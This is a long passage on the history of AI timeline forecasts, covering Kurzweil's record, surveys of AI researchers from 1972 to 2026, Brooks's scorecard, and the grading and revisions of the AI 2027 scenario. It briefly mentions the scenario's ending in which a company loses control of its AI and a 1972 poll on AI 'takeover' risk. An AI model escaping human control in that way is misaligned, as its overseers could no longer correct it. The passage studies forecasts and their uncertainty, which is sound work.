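His forecast of computing prices for 2019 was also wrong. The $4,000 computer he had in mind would have cost about $6,000 by then, after inflation. A blog post, *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compares his figure with an Apple desktop computer and finds a shortfall of about 1,000 times. That comparison is rather unkind, because game consoles offered far more computing for the money. Twelve of the consoles released in November 2020 would have cost about $6,000 and together performed 144 trillion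 operations per second at their peak, still about 140 times slower than he forecast. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, closing that gap takes until about 2031, two years after he expected the AI to arrive.

Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of studying the shape of a curve and ignoring what produces it. Around 2000, chip engineers already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop delivering the usual gains in speed. Luu recalls that this was so widely known that it came up in undergraduate classes.

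The software predictions in the 1999 book are better evidence about AI, and Kurzweil did fairly well on them. One reader commented below *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, such as chips made of carbon nanotubes, but that his predictions of speech recognition, automatic transcription and live translation had come true by 2020, though only in the previous few years. Kurzweil also expected that by 2019 computers would use most of their computing power for massively parallel neural networks and "genetic algorithms", which imitate evolution. He was wrong about genetic algorithms, but few people in 1999 expected so much of neural networks.

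Kurzweil was mostly wrong about where the software would come from. Human-level AI could still arrive by 2029, but brain scans and cheap personal computers would have contributed little to it.

### How much credit he deserves so far

RIA Novosti quotes Kurzweil as recalling that his 2029 date alarmed people in 1999, and that Stanford held a conference of 1,000 people to discuss it. He says the attendees agreed that it would happen but thought it would take 100 years. This is his own account, and he thinks he has won the argument, but later surveys of researchers also mostly gave dates well after 2029. By 2026 his date no longer looked extreme, since OpenAI was aiming to fully automate AI research by 2028.

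He also kept his date, while Good, Moravec and Yudkowsky each changed their estimates by ten years or more. His date for human-level AI was thirty years away in 1999 and is three years away now. Kurzweil is therefore an exception to the joke in Quiggin's subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away.

A forecaster should change a date when the basis for it fails. Kurzweil kept 2029 even though his price forecast failed and researchers didn't reverse-engineer the brain. He has changed his predictions about ageing, however. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was giving 2029 for this, and RIA Novosti quotes him as expecting to solve ageing in the next five to ten years. He deserves credit for taking human-level AI by 2029 seriously when most experts did not.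 If it arrives on time, he will have been right about the year and the importance of growing computing power, but only partly right about the reasons.

The prediction for 2029 is still open. It claims both that a computer will pass the wager's test and that computers will do everything people can do. A chatbot might pass the test and still be unable to learn a job as a new employee does, in which case Kurzweil would win the bet but be wrong about the second claim.

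The prediction for 2045 is also open, but it may never be possible to score all of it. Nobody has a scale for measuring a millionfold increase in intelligence, and a "profound and disruptive transformation" could describe many things that fall short of Kurzweil's Singularity. The robots in the capillaries, which he expects to connect people's brains to computers over the internet from the early 2030s, are easier to check. If nothing like them exists by 2040, the merger will be in serious doubt, whatever AI can do by then.

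## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972–2026

Good, Moravec and Kurzweil all chose to publish their predictions. A survey also includes researchers who would never have published one, so it better reflects what the whole field expects. The earliest known survey about human-level AI is from 1972, and the computer scientists who answered it were more cautious than the men whose predictions became famous.

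### The poll of 1972

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, presented the answers more readably. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (The total is 101% because of rounding.)

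In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Nearly three quarters of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 thought human-level machines were more than twenty years away.

People who published predictions in those years were much more optimistic. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* covers 65 public statements about human-level AI that were originally collected for Yudkowsky's institute. The median predicted wait was 30 years, and all six statements from before 1980 predicted a shorter one. If the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than the later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (½)⁶, or about 1.6%.

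The median respondent in 1972 expected to wait fifty years, until 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that respondents apparently had only five options, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. Even so, the median wait in the 1972 survey was longer than in most surveys since 2009.

Everyone who answered 50 years or less was wrong, since 2022 passed without human-level AI, but the other 42% may still be right. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper gives little detail about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The respondents were split roughly evenly on whether a "takeover" by AI was a negligible or a substantial risk.

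### The later surveys

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey until 2005. That year, 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing gave a median date of 2085, though few of them worked in AI. In 2006 the median respondent at AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, expected to wait more than fifty years for computers that could simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

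*AI Timeline Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2015; last updated in 2024) lists 20 surveys. From 2009 on, most organizers asked for probabilities, usually by having respondents name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. The table shows the years given for a 50% chance in the best-known surveys, including one AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | 50% year |
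|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, at the AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Not known | Pass the Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13: AGI-12 conference | 72 | 65% | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| The same: conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | The same | 2048 |
| The same: Greek Association for AI | 26 | 10% | The same | 2050 |
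| The same: 100 leading AI researchers | 29 | 29% | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | The same | 2042 |

The definitions become more demanding further down the table. A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person could still be worse than people at some jobs and cost more than they do, but AI Impacts' definition allows neither. The 50% years in AI Impacts' list range from 2035, in interviews by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012, to 2074, in a 2018 survey of 164 conference attendees. Kruel asked only about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and assumed that no catastrophe would interrupt progress.

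The respondents also changed. AGI-09 and AGI-12 were conferences for people trying to build general AI, who had reason to think it feasible. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) complained in its review of the early surveys that most had reached either such enthusiasts or people who mostly weren't AI scientists. Enthusiasm seems to affect predictions. In the collection of public statements made since 2000, the median date is 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers.

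In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom found a smaller gap in the same direction. The leading researchers' median date was ten years later than that of the AGI-12 attendees. Only 29 of the 100 leading researchers answered, and those who thought the question silly probably had less reason to reply.

In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, experts predicted later dates than non-experts. The median was 2061 for the 200 AI experts, 2065 for the 101 robotics experts and 2039 for the 548 non-experts.

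AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later, with differences ranging from 23 years later to two years earlier. One would expect this if people with surprising views are more eager to publish them.

### How AI Impacts chose its respondents

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, tried to avoid relying on volunteers. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had recently published at any of six leading AI research venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team paid respondents about $50 each, sent many reminders, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". People with strong feelings about human-level AI therefore had no special reason to open the invitation.

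The 15% response rate is higher than the roughly 10% that an analysis of 199 surveys suggests for mailings of more than 20,000. The response rate matters less than whether the people who replied differed from those who didn't. The team looked up details of many non-respondents and found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. Those in this group who did reply expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

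The 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who are among the people closest to the newest systems, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

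### A date that moved closer

In 2016 the researchers expected to wait 45 years for machines that could do every task, and by the end of 2024 they expected to wait 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that had passed, and the other 19 are because researchers moved their predicted date earlier.

Almost all of that change came after 2022. The predicted year hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The most likely cause is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those fourteen months.

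Some of the drop could have come from asking different people, because in 2023 Grace's team surveyed researchers who had published at six venues instead of two. But the team used the same six venues in 2024, and the date moved closer again, by five years.

The shift to earlier dates doesn't show that 2042 is right. The group has moved its date 18 years earlier since 2022 and may move it earlier again, and these answers are already two years old.

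### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any job better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents give much later dates for this than for machines that can do every task. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 years in the 2024 survey, which put full automation in 2098.

This makes no sense if one takes the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation of occupations should become possible no later than the year in which machines can do every task. In both questions, respondents are also told to consider what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage.

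*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the team asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations, so the conflicting answers came from different people. Because the team assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same views. Portfolio reports that the team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it thinks the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute.

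One plausible explanation is that "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs. Someone who pictures a surgeon or a plumber can see what is difficult about the work, while "every task" is too abstract to suggest any specific obstacle. The abstract question would then produce overconfidence. Alternatively, people asked about jobs may imagine hospitals and unions and ignore the instruction to consider only feasibility.

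*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the gap look more reasonable than it is. It describes the earlier date as one for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which was Müller and Bostrom's definition, but Grace's team asked about every task. People could consistently expect machines to meet Müller and Bostrom's definition decades before full automation.

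Changing the wording thus shifted the answer by more than half a century, about three times as much as eight years of progress in AI did. Respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when they read the question. It is a mistake to quote 2042 as the year researchers expect human-level AI without mentioning 2098.

The trend is more reliable than either date, because Grace's team has kept the questions almost identical. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait fell by one to five decades between 2022 and 2023, depending on the question. Between 2023 and 2024, the predicted date for full automation moved about 18 years closer. Researchers clearly came to expect human-level AI sooner, though their answers don't show how soon.

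The researchers were also very unsure. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of machines that could do every task by 2027, 50% by 2047, and 90% by 2186. Grace herself sees little reason to think such forecasts "highly reliable". She defends collecting them because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about it.

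Hanson asked a different question, and the answers imply much later dates. In an informal survey of about ten AI experts, he asked how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years. About half said 5–10%, and nearly all the others said less. At 10% every 20 years, going all the way to human ability would take 200 years. This assumes a constant pace, but only one of the six experts who commented on the pace thought it was increasing.

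An advantage of Hanson's approach is that it asks experts about something they have seen. But when AI Impacts asked a much larger group similar questions in 2016, a first look at the answers didn't suggest such long waits, and 67% of the group said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

### Milestones that arrived early

The dates by which surveys since 2009 gave human-level AI a 50% chance are all still in the future, so nobody can yet score those predictions. Many of the same researchers also predicted when AI would reach narrower achievements, and for several of these the predicted date has passed or the achievement came early.

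Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected that by 2026 AI would be able to write a high-school essay that would earn good marks. Language models could do this by early 2023.

The respondents of 2023 had already seen those models. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would, without help:

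- build a website that processes payments
- download a large language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose
- write a song that listeners could not distinguish from a new one by a popular musician

The first two have almost certainly happened. Anthropic's systems, for example, now routinely fine-tune models as part of the AI research they carry out. The song is harder to judge because the result depends on which listeners the machine has to fool.

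The Turing test prediction is harder to judge. The median date by which AGI-09 attendees gave AI a 50% chance of passing was 2040. AI Impacts notes that people sometimes take "passing the Turing test" to mean only holding a normal conversation. By that standard, GPT-4.5 passed in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, 15 years before the median date. The prediction is still open if the attendees meant hours of questioning by experts.

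The clearest case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. It asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress, and adds that the institute had found the same tendency in a September 2025 paper.

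In 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These mathematical problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up and AI did enough of the work, the quarter who said 30% will look much too doubtful.

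Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts for five benchmarks and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on the benchmarks related to AI research and development. Half of these forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, which is unusually early. Their accuracy is modest evidence for their view of the near future, but little evidence for their view of the following decade, because they were predicting test scores only one year ahead.

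The milestones that AI reached early are all tasks done on a computer, and most are easy to mark right or wrong, which makes them easier for companies to train for. Researchers who underestimated progress in programming may not have underestimated progress in physical work such as plumbing. AI Impacts' definition requires both, so the evidence suggests that 2042 is too late but doesn't show by how much.

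### The institute's 2026 panel

In April and May 2026, the same institute asked its panel about AGI, along with a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

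Journalists can easily misreport a conditional median as an ordinary one. Someone who holds both of the experts' median views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%. Her ordinary median is later, in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

This date is eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042, probably in large part because the panel had different members and answered different questions. The institute's demanding definition doesn't explain the difference, since AI Impacts requires machines to do physical work as well, and more cheaply than people, which the institute does not. The panel also answered more than a year later, after a period of rapid progress that would more likely have made its date earlier. Eight years is not a large disagreement given how much the wording of a question affects the answers.

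The panel's other answers suggest that its experts expected progress to slow. They predicted scores on a measure by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The measure estimates the length of software task, in the time it takes a human expert, that a system can complete 80% of the time. The best system scored 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030.

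Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate systems would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert therefore either expected the pace to drop sharply after 2026 or hadn't compared the two answers. The superforecasters were more consistent, expecting 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028. The institute also asked members of the public, who expected three hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2037.

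### Disagreement among the researchers

According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Those executives have products to sell, but researchers also disagree with one another. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself but not on when, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies.

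Researchers at AI companies see new systems before anyone else, so their views deserve weight, and a survey with too few of them may give a date that is too late. But like the attendees of AGI-09, they have chosen to work where people expect success, so a survey of them alone would probably give a date that is too early.

The earliest dates in any recent survey come from a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran online in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is therefore three to five years, or around 2029 to 2031.

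The sample is small, and the definition is much easier to meet than the institute's. The system has to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. A researcher could reasonably say such a system exists and still not expect one that beats nine out of ten professionals in every office job until 2050.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. Two thirds of the researchers thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, but 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have given both answers. Unless they contradicted themselves, they were predicting that a breakthrough nobody had yet made would come within five years.

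## AI 2027 and other forecasts with public scoring, 2018–2026

People who answer surveys seldom have to account for their dates later. Since 2018, a few forecasters have published detailed predictions under their own names and then scored them, in one case every few months. None of them has a long record yet, but if a forecast includes intermediate steps that readers can check, they can see which part of the reasoning went wrong before the final date arrives.

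### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent many years at MIT, thought most public claims about AI were far too optimistic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space flight, which he planned to score every year for 32 years. In his first self-appraisal, Brooks (2019) explains that "NET" means no earlier than a given year, "BY" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050.

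| Prediction | Brooks's date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory NET 2023; in use 2025 | Roughly right |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Failed: it came early |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Open |
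| An AI with the continuous existence of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has sold driverless rides around San Francisco since 2023, nine years before Brooks thought it possible. Waymo's staff sometimes advise the cars remotely, which Brooks could raise as an objection, but they don't drive them. He did better on chatbots, which could hold long conversations by 2023 and recall earlier ones by 2025, although regular users still learn to recognize the phrases that chatbots repeat.

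A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so Brooks's prediction about a robot like a dog will count as correct even if nobody ever builds one. He noticed this problem, and said he might eventually use a separate colour for events that still hadn't happened years after the date he gave. Some of his early successes were also very easy. One prediction he made on 1 January 2018, that academics would start grumbling about the limits of deep learning by 2017, had already come true, as he noted at the time.

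Brooks gave no date for human-level AI. His prediction about the six-year-old rules out human-level robots before 2050, but an AI that worked only on a computer might not contradict it.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes shorter-term forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the graders counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right. The score means little without a measure of how hard the predictions were, since a forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only what is nearly certain.

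### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed forecast of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It is a scenario that describes the next few years almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who checked Moravec's book, had worked at OpenAI. He wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others, and their group is now called the AI Futures Project.

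The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals:

1. In 2025, AI agents order takeaways unreliably, while more specialized agents start to change how programmers work. OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.
2. In 2026, AI automates much of the company's coding, and China merges its AI projects to catch up.
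3. In early 2027, AI can do all of the company's coding.
4. During the rest of 2027, AI takes over the research as well, and each generation of systems helps build a better one until they reach superintelligence.

The scenario then splits into two endings. The company either races on and loses control of its AI or slows down in time to prevent that.

This forecast adds dates to Good's intelligence explosion. It starts with coding because AI researchers spend much of their time writing programs, which automated coders would speed up. Research as a whole would speed up less than coding, because researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

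Many readers took the title as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 had been its modal (single most likely) year, and that its medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might, for example, give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% spread over later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the scenario will have been wrong about the date, but the group's medians at publication will not yet have failed.

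### The model behind the date

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended the trend in time horizons, METR's measure of the software tasks AI can complete.

The calculation works like Moravec's, except that the target is the horizon a superhuman coder would need instead of the brain's computing power. In April 2026, when the best system's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, Kokotajlo thought that automating coding would take a horizon of about one working year, or some 2,000 hours, and that horizons were doubling every four months. That requires

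log₂(2,000 / 1.5) ≈ 10.4 doublings,

which would take three and a half years and end in October 2029. His median that month was mid-2028. An acceleration would account for the difference. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 10.4 doublings take about 27 months and end in July 2028.

The main criticism of the model concerns this acceleration. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, the doublings add up to

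4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

after which the horizon is infinite. It makes no difference whether the calculation starts from a horizon of an hour or a second. Yudkowsky's calculation from the 1990s had the same structure, with each doubling taking half as long instead of nine tenths as long. There is an argument for some acceleration, because an AI that matched experts on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so at some point the curve has to leave any steady exponential. But this argument doesn't show when that happens, and a few years of measurements can't settle it.

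Lifland lengthened his forecast somewhat in May 2025 after early feedback. An outside critic then went through the model in detail and found several mistakes. Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the critic $500 and promised to fix most of the mistakes, but said the criticism didn't overturn their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. That reply was reasonable, because "a serious possibility" is a weak claim that doesn't need an accurate model, but it was less satisfactory as a defence of the model itself.

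By August 2026 the group had largely accepted the objection. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method was serviceable but had "huge weaknesses". They said nobody knew which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does, and that disagreements about the curve could lead to "vastly different predictions".

### Grading the scenario

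In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario, so a pace of 50% means that the quantity moved half as fast as predicted.

| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
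| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. It averaged the scores by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which would have counted for nearly half the total. The group had a good reason to choose the less flattering average, and that choice makes its self-assessment more credible than Kurzweil's. In July 2026 it revised the figure to "more like 75%", and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%.

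*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier and more generous assessment by a reader that autumn, found that essentially everything the scenario expected by August had happened by the end of September. A delay of one month in about six is a little over 80% of the predicted pace. The reader noted, however, that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

The scenario's errors on software tests and revenue were common. In a survey of forecasters covering the same year, respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by December, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

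### Errors found within a year

The founders of AI gave few checkable intermediate steps, but within ten months the grading of *AI 2027* revealed two errors in the reasoning behind its predicted date.

The first was a mistake in a graph, where the group had published a curve of coding horizons that didn't match its own model. METR's horizons were growing at 66% of the pace shown by the published curve, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model. Anyone who relied on the graph would have concluded that AI progress was about a third slower than predicted, when it was slightly faster.

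The second error was in the estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of the time. The forecasters lowered their estimate of the starting point, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original one for April 2025. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work, had scored only 17% mainly because of this correction. The predicted rate of improvement was not that far off.

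The August review found more misses, mostly about politics. The scenario expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but this had not happened. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, though the group wondered whether it had picked a bad survey to measure it. These errors matter to the story but have little effect on the forecast date of automated coding.

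Grading near-term predictions can't establish whether an intelligence explosion will follow. Revenue and test scores could match the forecast until AI research proved hard to automate. The group acknowledged in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Turning a pace into a date

The scenario begins in April 2025, or 2025.25. If it puts an event at time s and reality moves at a constant fraction p of its pace, the event should happen at

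2025.25 + (s − 2025.25) / p.

In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the scenario begins. At 75% of that pace, AI would get there in 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years, in the summer of 2027.

| Pace | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
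| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |

Ten percentage points of pace shift the date of superintelligence by more than six months, so the choice of average matters.

The formula also assumes a constant pace, but the group expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. Allowing for this moved the dates for 65% to mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI that speeds up its own development would make the dates earlier.

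### Medians that moved later and then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median forecasts several times, though not always for the same event. One event is the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so capable that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which meets the same kind of test with the whole research staff in place of the programmers.

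| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025, then reversed most of that change in April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the reversal mainly to faster progress on METR's measure. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

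In August the group added two new methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives programmers no help, so the second method extrapolates uplift minus one, using a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, putting the automated coder in May 2028.

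One reader objected in a comment on the post that even a very large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without programmers. If some part of the job still needs a person, firing everyone stops the work. This is a strong objection to the simple calculation, and the group's full model doesn't resolve it, because the model rests on the disputed assumption that AI will eventually do every coding task.

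All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for a little more confidence. The agreement justifies no more than that, because the forecasters chose the inputs by judgement, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been biased towards the dates they already believed. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for it.

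### The November forecast

On 10 November 2026 the group published much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would exist before 2028. Lifland's median had moved about three years in less than three months.

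The biggest reason was a report that METR had published five days earlier, after studying Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, the chance of a speedup at least this large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model. The group estimated that AI's speedup of its own development was now five months ahead of the scenario.

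The group then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

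These results are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic. Its staff's reports may also be exaggerated. People using its best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, but programmers in METR's earlier trial badly misjudged how AI affected their productivity.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't check it. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Its conclusion that progress has sped up is still the best independent evidence available, but it is a poor basis for choosing between forecasts of 2027 and 2029.

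Figures from other companies suggest a slower pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google about the work their staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. This is a serious objection to forecasts that extend METR's time horizons. It applies less to the November report, because Anthropic has not released comparable data and may have moved ahead of the others.

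In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress. The question is fair, because if one report can move a median forecast by three years, forecasters either gave too little weight to earlier evidence or are now giving too much to the report.

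Since August the group's forecasts, including the November one, have been conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. The group is now urging companies to slow down. If they pause and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the November forecast will not have failed, because its condition will not have been met.

Scoring may also become harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR on 20 November 2026 that the model abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

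### Dates from company heads

Some predictions by the heads of AI companies have come due. In March 2024 Musk wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year. That prediction failed at the end of 2025. In the same post he expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, which is still open. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code he meant, but as a statement about programmers in general, the prediction failed in September 2025.

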